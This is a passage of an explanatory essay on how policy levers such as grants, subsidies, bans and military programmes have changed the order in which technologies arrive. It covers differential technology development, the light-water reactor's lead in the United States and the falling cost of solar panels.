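# Which policy levers have changed the order in which technologies arrive

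## What it means to change the order in which technologies arrive

Two technologies arrive in the order in which they become usable. Governments, foundations and companies affect this order all the time without intending to, because every decision about what to fund or forbid favours some inventions over others. Sometimes they affect it deliberately. For example, a government may want a cipher that can withstand a new kind of computer to be in use before anyone builds that computer, or a clean source of power to be cheap before growing countries build their grids around coal.

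The levers are research grants, promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, prizes, bans, moratoria (temporary halts to a line of research or use), export controls, and liability rules, which settle who pays when a product does harm. Any of them can speed research up or slow it down, but whether one has changed which technology came first is a separate question and harder to answer.

### Order and pace

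Suppose technology A needs 100 units of work, technology B needs 120, and each receives 10 units a year. A arrives in year 10 and B in year 12, so A has a two-year lead. The examples below show how five policies affect those dates.

| Policy | Units a year for A | Units a year for B | A arrives | B arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 10 | 10 | year 10 | year 12 |
| Double both budgets | 20 | 20 | year 5 | year 6 |
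| Move 2 units a year from A to B | 8 | 12 | year 12.5 | year 10 |
| Add 4 units a year to B | 10 | 14 | year 10 | year 8.6 |
| Halt A for three years | 0, then 10 | 10 | year 13 | year 12 |

Doubling both budgets makes both technologies arrive sooner but doesn't change their order. It also cuts A's lead from two years to one, so if A is the protection and B the danger, people have half as long to put the protection in place. Moving 2 units a year from A to B reverses the order without changing total effort. The last two policies also reverse the order, but one raises total spending and the other delays A without bringing B forward, so each changes both order and pace. Most real policies also change both.

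In the table, a technology's arrival date is the work it needs divided by the work done on it each year, so B arrives first only if its yearly budget is more than 120/100, or 1.2, times A's. Multiplying both budgets by the same number doesn't change that ratio. Shifting a little over 0.9 units a year from A to B, less than a twentieth of the total, is enough to make B arrive first if the shift is made from the start. A funder who waits until year 8, when A has 20 units of work left and B has 40, must move more than 3.3 units a year to get the same reversal.

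Acting early on a technology is awkward because that is when people know least about it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which those with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

The example also treats A and B as independent, but many technologies depend on others. Telescopes need clear glass, and the telegraph needs electricity. Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight. If B depends on A, no amount of funding can make B arrive first. Policy can change the order of two technologies only if each can be developed without the other.

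### Three meanings of arrival

"Arrival" can mean first invention, when a design or demonstration establishes the principle; first working use, when the technology does its job outside the workshop; or wide use. These dates may be far apart, and the order of two technologies may depend on which meaning is used. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but, as Sandberg notes, builders completed most of the machine only in 1991. The mechanical computer was therefore invented more than a century before the electronic one but first worked decades after it, although Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

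Safety devices can have the same gap between invention and effective use. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from using the weapon. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed their real adoption for many years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Dating the arrival of this protection from the invention of the locks would include years in which they protected very little.

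### How money and rules reach the inventor

Economists distinguish push funding, such as grants, which pays for research before any result exists, from pull funding, which pays only for a result. Pull funding includes prizes, guaranteed prices and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product that meets a stated specification or to top up its price. With push funding, the funder bears the risk of failure and has to pick the researchers. Pull funding shifts that risk to the inventor, but the funder has to describe the wanted result well enough to recognise it.

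The theory of directed technical change holds that prices, market size and rules determine what inventors work on. A larger market spreads the fixed cost of research over more sales. When an input is expensive, inventions that use less of it are worth more. A ban removes the reward for improving the banned product and creates one for developing a replacement. A tax or ban can therefore redirect research even when the government does not know what will be invented. In the example above, researchers choose to move their units of work from A to B once B looks more profitable.

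An early lead can also grow through path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make later use of the same technology cheaper and its rivals harder to adopt. According to Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the starting point has a large effect on the end point when path dependence is strong, but little effect when it is weak. One mechanism is learning through production. Sandberg gives a price fall of about 20% for each doubling of cumulative output as fairly typical of industry. If two technologies start at the same price and follow that rule, one that gets three doublings ahead sells for about half the price of the other (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so buyers choose it and their purchases widen the gap. Sandberg lists further advantages of coming first: investment flows to the early technology, its makers set the standard, users gather where other users already are, and legislators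 write the rules around it. A change in order that lasts only a few years can therefore have consequences for much longer.

To tell whether a policy had an effect, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the policy affected with the change in a similar group that it did not. Suppose a government subsidises one field, and patents there rise from 100 a year to 150, while patents in a comparable field without the subsidy rise from 80 to 110. The estimated effect of the subsidy is the difference between the two increases, 50 minus 30, or 20 patents a year. This is correct only if patents in both fields would have risen by the same amount without the subsidy. Studies of the order in which technologies arrive face a further problem, because the subsidy may have drawn researchers out of the comparison field. If it did, patents there rose by less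 than they otherwise would have, which makes the estimate larger and makes a transfer of effort look like new invention. The estimate is then a fairly good measure of the shift between the fields but a poor measure of the change in the overall pace of invention.

### Differential technology development

The best-developed case for choosing the order on purpose is called differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk, or delaying those that raise it, so that protection comes first. In China's Warring States period, the school of Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical. Sandberg suggests that this may be the earliest attempt at differential technology development.

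The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least if many independent powers could build it without rare materials or large plants. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, but for others, such as destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom held that people can still affect "the rate of development of various technologies and potentially the sequence" in which they appear, though the word "potentially" shows less confidence about order than about pace. He recommended slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying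 biological weapons.

Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which many later writers treat as its source. The seminar text *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* quotes the principle as a call to slow the "development" of dangerous technologies, whereas the word in the 2002 paper was "implementation". The new wording shifts the target from use to invention, and a policy lever that affects one may not affect the other.

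*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the academic literature on responsible innovation. In a post introducing the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues described it as, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively, and said they had considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing". The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), defines their approach as using the interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks across a whole portfolio. This is more modest than sorting inventions into good and bad, because a technology counts as risk-reducing only in relation to another technology and a stated risk. They cite low-emission energy, of which solar power is the standard example, as evidence that managing the timing of technologies can work. They argue that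 policymakers must be able to foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing relative to others, and they find that both are "sometimes viable".

Both versions distinguish three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg, a co-author, illustrates at more length.

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture does this to a fossil-fuel power station, and a permissive action link does it to a warhead.
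- Defensive technologies protect people from a risky technology without changing it. A vaccine against an engineered virus would be a clear case. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags here, on the ground that the basic car stays as it was, though one could as well call them safety technologies.
- Substitute technologies give the same benefit with less risk. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, carried by a transmissible virus. A delivery method without the virus might achieve the same end and could not spread out of control.

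Deciding which technologies are protective is harder than these examples suggest. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that a shield against long-range missiles looks purely defensive, yet many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme thought it would make a first strike more tempting for the side that had it. A vaccine can also help an attacker who has taken it and whose victims have not. Bostrom's 2002 list illustrates the problem. It recommends surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. It also recommends reaching superintelligence early, because a superintelligent machine could help to manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to manage the machine. Nielsen supposes that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and suspects that people classify technologies according to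 whichever danger is most discussed at the time. Hindsight makes old technologies somewhat easier to classify, but a funder choosing among new ones doesn't have it.

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. House locks are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power did not end it, but plausibly stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor by making them more expensive to develop. A ban may only need to delay a technology to change the order in which technologies arrive.

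### Whether technologies come when their time is ripe

All of this assumes that the order could have been different. Skeptics have long argued that an invention appears once the knowledge and demand for it exist, regardless of who is working at the time or what governments do.

The most general doubt concerns which technologies people end up with. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, a neglected capability still arrives, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom did not treat the conjecture as certain. It fails if some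 capability is physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people try, or if people could develop some technology but never do.

Sandberg adds that if a single actor can introduce a technology, preventing it requires every actor to hold back. Suppose each actor independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, perhaps by misjudging the danger. The chance that at least one does so is 64% with 20 actors and above 99% with 100. Having many actors also makes a safety technology more likely, since it needs only one willing funder.

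The historical evidence for ripeness consists mainly of inventions and discoveries that people made more than once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922. Robert Merton had found some 260 by 1961, according to a passage by Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other people made them again without knowing of his work.

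A list of inventions made more than once cannot show how common they are, however, because nobody compiled a matching list of inventions made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to estimate the rate. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 1.2% had already been beaten to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein used a database in which structural biologists deposit their models before publication, and found that teams had independently worked on the same or closely related structures for 2.9% of proteins. The figure is far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02% of the successful applications from the corresponding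 years. Clancy also looks at later reinvention and arrives at an upper limit of roughly 8% of patents per decade, but does not put much weight on it.

Clancy then applies these rates to an idea whose discoverer drops out. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is between 54% and 67%, so rediscovery within that time is far from inevitable. These odds are for an idea picked at random, however, and most ideas are minor. Important ones attract more people. In Hill and Stein's main data, the most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If the yearly chance for an important idea were 10% (Clancy's illustrative figure, not an estimate), only 12% of such ideas would still be missing after twenty years. Clancy concludes that the main body of technical knowledge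 would develop in much the same way without particular discoverers, but the smaller ideas that branch from it could differ.

Periods when rival countries stopped sharing research support this. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides of the First World War and found that their subjects grew less similar with each year of fighting. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

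In the draft *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr raises a different objection to the inference. Two people invent the same thing because they share the same background knowledge, and nothing guarantees that this knowledge will exist. For Mokyr, the useful question is whether there would have been a light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, not whether there would have been one without Edison. Even where the knowledge exists, somebody has to turn it into a working technique, and a society has to choose that technique over others. Cases of double invention are evidence about whether somebody will develop the technique, but much weaker evidence about whether the knowledge will exist or the technique will be widely used.

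### What eventual arrival leaves open

Even if the completion conjecture is true, it does not determine when each technology arrives. Bostrom accepts that the choice of which research to fund may bring some capabilities sooner, and that the result of obtaining them all may depend on the order in which they arrive. Sandberg argues that nothing obvious required long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and that the reverse order might have spared the Americas their great epidemics. Many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and some are not developed until long after they become possible. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Clancy expects the major technological paradigms to arrive eventually, but still thinks that policy can have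 a large effect on their timing and order.

The rates of double invention support the same conclusion when read as waiting times. At Clancy's 10% a year, the case most favourable to ripeness, the chance that a second discoverer has appeared reaches one half only after six or seven years. In the example of A and B, B would easily arrive first if A were delayed that long. An idea can therefore arrive after its rival even if it is nearly certain to arrive within a generation.

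When many teams are chasing the same result, a policy can change the order only if it changes the pace of the whole field or of a rival field. Bell and Gray were so close together that a policy stopping either one would hardly have delayed the telephone. If the conjecture is right, a dangerous technology can't be kept away for good, so the most anyone can hope for is to change the order and gain a period in which the protection exists before the danger does.

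A claim that some policy won such time, or changed an order for any other reason, therefore has four questions to answer.

1. Which two technologies is the policy supposed to have put in order, and by which meaning of arrival? A success story with only one technology in it is a story about pace.
2. Which of the two would have come first without the lever? This is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy, and usually the weakest part of the record. The best evidence is a rival that was already ahead, or a comparable country or field that the policy did not touch.
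3. How long was the lead? A few months may be too short for anyone to use the first technology before the second appears, while a few years may be enough for path dependence to take hold.
4. Did the overall pace change too? A lever that brought both technologies forward may have shortened the lead it was meant to create, and one that delayed both may have bought its order at the price of benefits that people had to wait for.

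## Naval research funding and the light-water reactor

Every commercial nuclear power station in the United States cools its reactor with ordinary water. In the 1950s engineers were working on many other designs, some of which produced electricity earlier. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that ordinary water won largely because the US Navy had wanted it for submarines. If Cowan is right, a military programme determined which civilian technology came into wide use first, although nobody had intended it to.

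### How the reactors differ

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the split releases heat and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. These neutrons start out at about 10,000 miles a second, but slow neutrons are much more likely to cause another split. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to a few miles a second. A power reactor also needs a coolant, a fluid that carries the heat away to make steam.

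| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | ordinary water | the same water | enriched uranium |
| Heavy water | heavy water | usually heavy water | natural or slightly enriched uranium |
| Gas-graphite | graphite | carbon dioxide or helium | natural or enriched uranium |

Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, does both jobs but also absorbs some of the neutrons. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, too little to keep a chain reaction going in light water, so light-water reactors need enriched fuel, which contains a larger share of it. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one, absorbs very few neutrons, and so does pure graphite. Reactors that use either can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive to make and a graphite core has to be large.

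A submarine reactor had to be small above all. According to Touran's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020), the physicist Alvin Weinberg and colleagues at the Oak Ridge laboratory recommended pressurized water because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, which allows a very compact reactor, and because naval engineers already knew how to handle water. An electricity company gains much less from a compact core and has to worry more about the price of fuel.

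### From the submarine to the power station

Captain Hyman Rickover went to Oak Ridge in 1946 to study nuclear propulsion and soon led the Navy's effort. He ran two projects in parallel, a pressurized-water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus* and a sodium-cooled one for the *Seawolf*. According to Touran, he at first preferred sodium, which was expected to allow silent pumps and high efficiency.

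Both projects drew on work intended for civilian power. The team that took over the water reactor included engineers from a gas-cooled power reactor project that the government had just cancelled. The sodium project came from a General Electric laboratory that had hoped to develop the world's first economic civilian reactor. In April 1950, less than eight months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear work, turned that reactor over to the submarine programme. It did so because the military situation was worsening and the civilian goal had proved harder than expected.

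Rickover skipped the usual small pilot reactor and had a full-scale prototype built in Idaho while a shipyard in Connecticut built the *Nautilus*. The prototype started up in March 1953, and the submarine first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The programme developed sealed pumps, valves, welding methods and ways of purifying the coolant, much of which civilian designers could reuse. The sodium-cooled prototype leaked, as did the system aboard the *Seawolf*, and the Navy eventually replaced the submarine's reactor with a pressurized-water one.

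The first civilian station came out of another naval project. President Eisenhower had withdrawn funding from a troubled reactor for aircraft carriers when the government wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and catch up with Britain in civilian nuclear power. The commission converted the carrier project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. Its capital cost was about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant, but its engineers helped later builders by discovering that uranium oxide, a ceramic, made surprisingly good fuel. Ten New England utilities then used oxide fuel in a pressurized-water plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which reached full power in January 1961 and cost 23% less than projected. General Electric's Dresden plant, which opened in 1960, let the water boil inside the reactor, a simpler design that relied heavily on the fuel and materials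 research already done for pressurized water.

Utilities were still hesitant. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon followed. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 plants sold on these terms, including one with a capped rather than fixed price. Both companies lost heavily on them and stopped the offers in mid-1966, but utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price over the next year and a half. Of 14 firms that had tried to supply reactors, only four won commercial orders, all for light-water reactors.

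### Cowan's argument

Cowan started from a model that the economist Brian Arthur published in 1989. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Some buyers naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every earlier adoption. As long as the two are nearly level, buyers follow their own preferences. If chance brings a run of buyers who favour the same technology, its lead can become large enough to win over those who would have preferred the other. From then on every purchase adds to the lead, and the market is locked in. A buyer switches from a preferred technology B to its rival A when

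A's lead in adoptions > B's initial advantage ÷ gain from each earlier adoption.

As a simplified example, suppose every buyer values a heavy-water reactor at 10 and a light-water reactor at 8, and each reactor already built adds 1 to the value of its type. If no reactors have been built at the start, every buyer chooses heavy water. But if a navy has already built three light-water reactors, light water is worth 11 to the first buyer, who chooses it, and 12 to the next. No one ever buys a heavy-water reactor, although it would have been worth more if equal numbers of each type had been built.

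Cowan identified two reasons why reactors might gain value in this way. One is learning by use, which makes a design cheaper and more reliable. The other is learning about payoffs. Nobody knows how good a design is until somebody has run it, so a cautious utility prefers a design with a decent record to an untested one that might be better. That choice produces more information only about the familiar design.

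According to this argument, the Navy paid for the early experience with light water, and that design was the closest to ready when the Cold War made the government impatient for a civilian power station. Fixed-price sales then turned its technical lead into a commercial one. By the time other designs could compete, manufacturers and utilities had already committed to light water.

Cowan also held that light water was probably not the best choice. Much of the evidence comes from Canada's heavy-water reactors, which ran well and can refuel without shutting down. Their record is suggestive, but Canada had different builders and regulators, and nobody built enough heavy-water plants in the United States for a fair comparison. The question of order doesn't depend on whether Cowan was right, because a head start can decide which technology comes into wide use first even if that technology is also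 the better one.

The American cost record fits poorly with the learning-by-use part of the argument. Gillespie and colleagues report that real construction costs rose by an average of 14% a year between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75. They also cite a statistical analysis by the US Energy Information Administration, which found that the experience of outside contractors had no significant effect on cost. Plants were getting larger and safety rules stricter, which may have hidden some learning, but repetition did not make light-water plants cheap. Operators eventually learned to run them more than 90% of the time, but only decades after the market had settled on light-water reactors.

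Learning about payoffs fits better, although much of the buyers' confidence had little to do with how full-scale plants performed. Each order made the next buyer more confident, but utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants began running at the end of the 1960s. They were relying on smaller demonstration plants and on fixed prices that turned out to be below cost.

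### Were the government trials fair?

Gillespie and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the commission concentrated on light-water reactors before commercial competition began because they had done best in its experiments and demonstration plants. Touran likewise considers the steady performance of the early light-water plants the fundamental reason for their success.

There is a good deal to support this. From 1955 the commission ran a demonstration programme in which it paid for research and sometimes for the reactor itself, while utilities contributed the rest of the plant. It supported several designs, and most of the alternatives went badly:

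- At Hallam, Nebraska, the metal cladding around the graphite ruptured in a sodium-cooled reactor, and the commission gave up on the design in 1964.
- At Piqua, Ohio, a reactor cooled by an oily hydrocarbon clogged with carbon deposits.
- The Fermi plant near Detroit, a sodium-cooled breeder (a reactor meant to make more fuel than it uses), partly melted down in 1966.

Light water started ahead of its rivals, however. Gillespie and colleagues include Rickover's prototype in their list of experimental power reactors, so some of the evidence for light water came directly from the Navy. That prototype started in 1953, as did the first boiling-water experiment. The first sodium-graphite and hydrocarbon-cooled reactors on the list date from 1957, and the first heavy-water reactor from 1960. When General Electric made its fixed-price offer in 1963, the rival demonstration plants were unfinished,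 in trouble or already abandoned. The gas-cooled plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, did not open until 1967, after the fixed-price offers had ended.

A head start doesn't fully explain the success of water-cooled reactors, because sodium-cooled reactors had one too. A small sodium-cooled breeder was running in 1951, two years before Rickover's water-cooled prototype. Rickover also oversaw a sodium-cooled submarine on the same hurried plan. This is about as close to a fair comparison as the history offers, and the water-cooled design won. Naval experience also didn't make every water-cooled reactor work well. Several designs passed the steam through the core a second time to make it hotter, and most of them performed very poorly.

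The trials are much weaker evidence about gas and heavy water, the designs that matter most to Cowan's case. In 1956 a congressional committee impressed by British progress told the commission to build a gas-cooled power reactor. Touran reports that the two firms that designed and built it had no experience with the type, and that the development team was not very committed to an idea imposed from above. Costs rose sharply, and the commission cancelled the reactor in 1966, just before loading the fuel. The main heavy-water demonstration was a small plant in South Carolina that started up in 1963. The American programme therefore provides fairly good grounds for preferring light water to sodium and hydrocarbon coolants, but little evidence about how gas or heavy water would have done with ten years of naval funding.

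### The cost of changing direction

In principle, the government could have used later research funding to undo an accidental early choice, and it did make one very large attempt to develop a different reactor. In 1966 the commission gave priority to the sodium-cooled breeder, and by 1968 the programme was using four fast reactors, 44 non-nuclear sodium test facilities and dozens of other installations. To pay for this, the commission cut back work on other alternatives, including reactors fuelled with molten salt. The planned demonstration breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee, never opened, and the government abandoned it for good in the early 1980s. Its failure shows that a large research budget was not enough to displace a design that utilities had already bought, though it doesn't prove that light water was unbeatable, because the breeder was a difficult technology.

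Such difficulty arises partly because redirecting researchers is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this with data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Most applicants propose their own topics, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a subject it chooses and invites applications. Myers compared the text of each invitation with scientists' earlier publications, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both, and then examined which scientists applied. The model accounted for the money on offer and the expected number of competitors.

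Moving a scientist by one standard deviation on this similarity scale took a fourfold increase in expected funding. That is a small change in research direction. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) also measures how strongly scientists keep to their own fields, reporting that being in the top 1% for similarity to an invitation had about 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

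These figures may be somewhat too high as a general estimate. Officials told Myers that they often used invitations to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have been avoiding those subjects for good reasons. Pressure from Congress may have pushed the other way, toward subjects that scientists already found promising. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and this benefit may outweigh the extra cost of redirecting research. But the redirection may not last. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), which summarises the earlier draft, reports that many researchers returned to their old interests when the grant ended.

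The figures for medical researchers, who choose their own grants, are useful here mainly as a guide to timing, because employers could reassign naval contractors in the 1950s. The engineers who joined the *Nautilus* project from the gas-cooled reactor had just lost their project, so moving them disrupted little work. By the time General Electric was designing Dresden, its nuclear departments had 2,250 scientists and engineers. Moving that many people to another kind of reactor would have meant discarding equipment and expertise that the company had already paid for.

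### What the Navy changed

Other types of reactor operated and supplied power before light-water reactors did. The first reactor, in 1942, used graphite. A sodium-cooled reactor was the first to generate electricity, and Britain's gas-graphite station at Calder Hall began supplying power in 1956, a year before the light-water station at Shippingport. The Navy may have affected which type came into wide use first, as light water did so ahead of gas-graphite and heavy water.

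Britain and Canada give some idea of what might have happened without the American submarine programme. Britain built its first power stations around gas and graphite, and Canada developed heavy water. Neither is a clean comparison, because the United States also had plants that enriched uranium for weapons, and a country without enriched fuel could not choose light water. France started with gas-graphite and later built pressurized-water reactors in large numbers, which could mean either that light water was better or that foreign experience had already made it the safer purchase. Even with enriched uranium, an American government without a naval programme would have had no carrier reactor to convert and no tested pumps, valves or fuel. The Navy probably did change the order of wide use in the United States, at least relative to gas and heavy water. The case that it put light water ahead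 of sodium is weaker, since sodium had similar support and failed.

Light water's lead was short at the demonstration stage. The plant at Rowe reached full power about two years before the South Carolina heavy-water plant started up and about six years before Peach Bottom opened. The lead was still long enough to matter, because the fixed-price sales of 1963 to 1966 took place after Rowe reached full power and before Peach Bottom opened. No other reactor type has since followed light water into wide commercial use in the United States.

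The overall pace of nuclear deployment changed as well. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that nuclear power took 12 years from its first commercial use to add a gigawatt of American capacity in a single year, compared with 26 years for wind and 28 for solar. Naval research was only part of the reason. The commission spent $12.7 billion (in 2010 dollars) on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents, and demand for electricity was growing by about 7% a year. This speed made light-water reactors' early lead more valuable. If utilities had ordered more slowly, they could have seen how Peach Bottom ran and what full-scale light-water plants cost before committing.

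## Subsidies and research funding for solar power

Governments deliberately promoted solar panels, whereas the US Navy helped light-water reactors get ahead of their rivals without intending to. Over about fifty years the United States, Japan, Germany and China paid for research, subsidised buyers or built up manufacturing. Solar power became much cheaper, but it is hard to say how much of the fall in cost policy caused, and harder still to say whether policy put solar ahead of other clean sources of power.

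### From satellites to rooftops

A photovoltaic panel turns sunlight directly into electricity, usually in cells cut from purified silicon. Bell Labs made the first modern silicon cell in 1954. According to the research group MacroPolo (2021), fossil fuels were so cheap that the cells had almost no market except NASA's satellites. Solar electricity cost $300,000 per megawatt-hour in its first commercial use in 1957, according to Bistline's review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*.

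After the oil embargo of 1973, the American government funded solar research and bought panels. It invested $2 billion between 1975 and 1985, according to PBS Wisconsin, but support weakened under President Reagan. Japanese electronics companies kept selling cells for niche uses. In 1994 Japan began the world's first major rooftop subsidy programme, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019). The rebate shrank each year and reached zero after ten years. *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet, 2012) argues that this schedule gave companies a clear idea of future demand and subsidies.

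In 2000, Germany passed a feed-in tariff, which guarantees the owner of a solar panel a price for each unit of electricity it produces. The price is fixed when the owner invests and is usually well above what other generators receive. Like a purchase commitment, the tariff is a form of pull funding, but the money goes to the panel's owner and reaches the manufacturer only through higher sales. Nemet reports that the tariff quadrupled the market, while German firms developed equipment that automated panel production.

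Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of them trained in Australia, then built much larger factories. China's share of world cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), while the global market grew eighteen-fold. From 2013 China was also the largest buyer.

| Year | Stage | Dollars per watt of panel |
|---|---|---|
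| 1976 | American research programme under way | over 100 (price) |
| 1980 | Use on the ground overtakes use in space | 29.07 (cost) |
| 2001 | Japan's rebates in their eighth year, Germany's tariff in its second | 4.08 (cost) |
| 2012 | Chinese factories lead production | 1.08 (cost) |
| 2019 | China is the largest market | under 0.50 (price) |

The costs are in 2015 dollars and come from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). The two prices, which include manufacturers' profits, come from the blog post *How Solar Energy Got So Cheap*. By the time of Bistline's review, solar electricity cost about $20 per megawatt-hour.

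### What the learning curve can prove

Since the 1970s solar panels have followed the usual industrial pattern, with costs falling by about 20% for each doubling of cumulative output. Economists call this relationship a learning curve or experience curve:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, ten doublings multiply output by 1,024 and reduce cost to about 10.7% of its starting level. A panel that began at $10 a watt would then cost $1.07. At the same rate, the fall from $4.08 in 2001 to $1.08 in 2012 would take about six doublings, or a 64-fold increase in cumulative output.

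Panel costs can fall with each doubling of cumulative output even when production has no effect on cost, so this pattern alone does not show that subsidies reduced costs by increasing output. Suppose discoveries in other industries made panels 7% cheaper every year, and cumulative output happened to double every three years. Each doubling would coincide with a 20% fall in cost (0.93³ = 0.80), even if manufacturers learned nothing from making panels. Falling costs can also increase output, because people buy more panels when panels get cheaper.

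Gerarden (2022) points out in *Demanding Innovation* that industry-wide learning curves cannot show whether subsidies led firms to innovate. If subsidies did not, governments might have done better to wait until panels were cheap and subsidise them then.

### Where the savings came from

Kavlak and colleagues analysed the cost of a solar panel based on how it is made, instead of using a learning curve. They split the cost into silicon, other materials, and expenses that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and equipment. They then divided the total by the panel's power output, allowing for faulty products. Using figures for 1980, 2001 and 2012, they calculated how much each change contributed to the fall in cost per watt.

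Higher efficiency, the share of incoming sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, contributed the most, at 23% of the fall in panel costs. It rose from 8% to 15.2%, which spread a panel's costs over more watts. Cheaper non-silicon materials contributed 21%, cheaper silicon 16%, and using less silicon 14%. Typical factories grew from making 1 megawatt of panels a year to 1,000, which accounted for 11% of the fall over the whole period but 36% of the fall after 2001.

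Kavlak and colleagues then traced each change to the kind of activity that produced it. They attributed 59% of the fall in cost to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning by doing, which they defined as small improvements from routine production. Learning on the factory floor therefore seems to explain little of the learning curve, though its share would be higher if routine production also helped to make wafers larger and thinner.

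They also estimated that policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, caused about 60% of the fall. Their data could not separate public from private research, so they assumed that half the gains from research were private and added that half (29.5%) to the gains from scale (22%) and learning (7%), for a total of 58.5%. If private research had contributed nothing, the figure would be roughly a third. Both figures attribute all the gains from a growing market to policy, although satellite builders and other niche customers would have bought some panels anyway. The 60% is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the subsidies' effect.

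Other industries helped too. Until the mid-2000s most solar manufacturers used silicon wafers that computer-chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues put the contribution from outside the solar industry at most at about 23%. Their totals reflect the early years more than the later ones, since $25 of the $28 fall in cost per watt came before 2001, when Germany's tariff was new and China's large factories did not yet exist.

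### The market without subsidies

Gerarden tried to estimate directly what would have happened between 2010 and 2015 without the subsidies. Some simple evidence suggests that subsidies affected sales. German purchases fell after the government cut its feed-in tariff in 2012, even though panels were still getting cheaper, and Japanese purchases rose after Japan introduced a feed-in tariff following the Fukushima nuclear accident.

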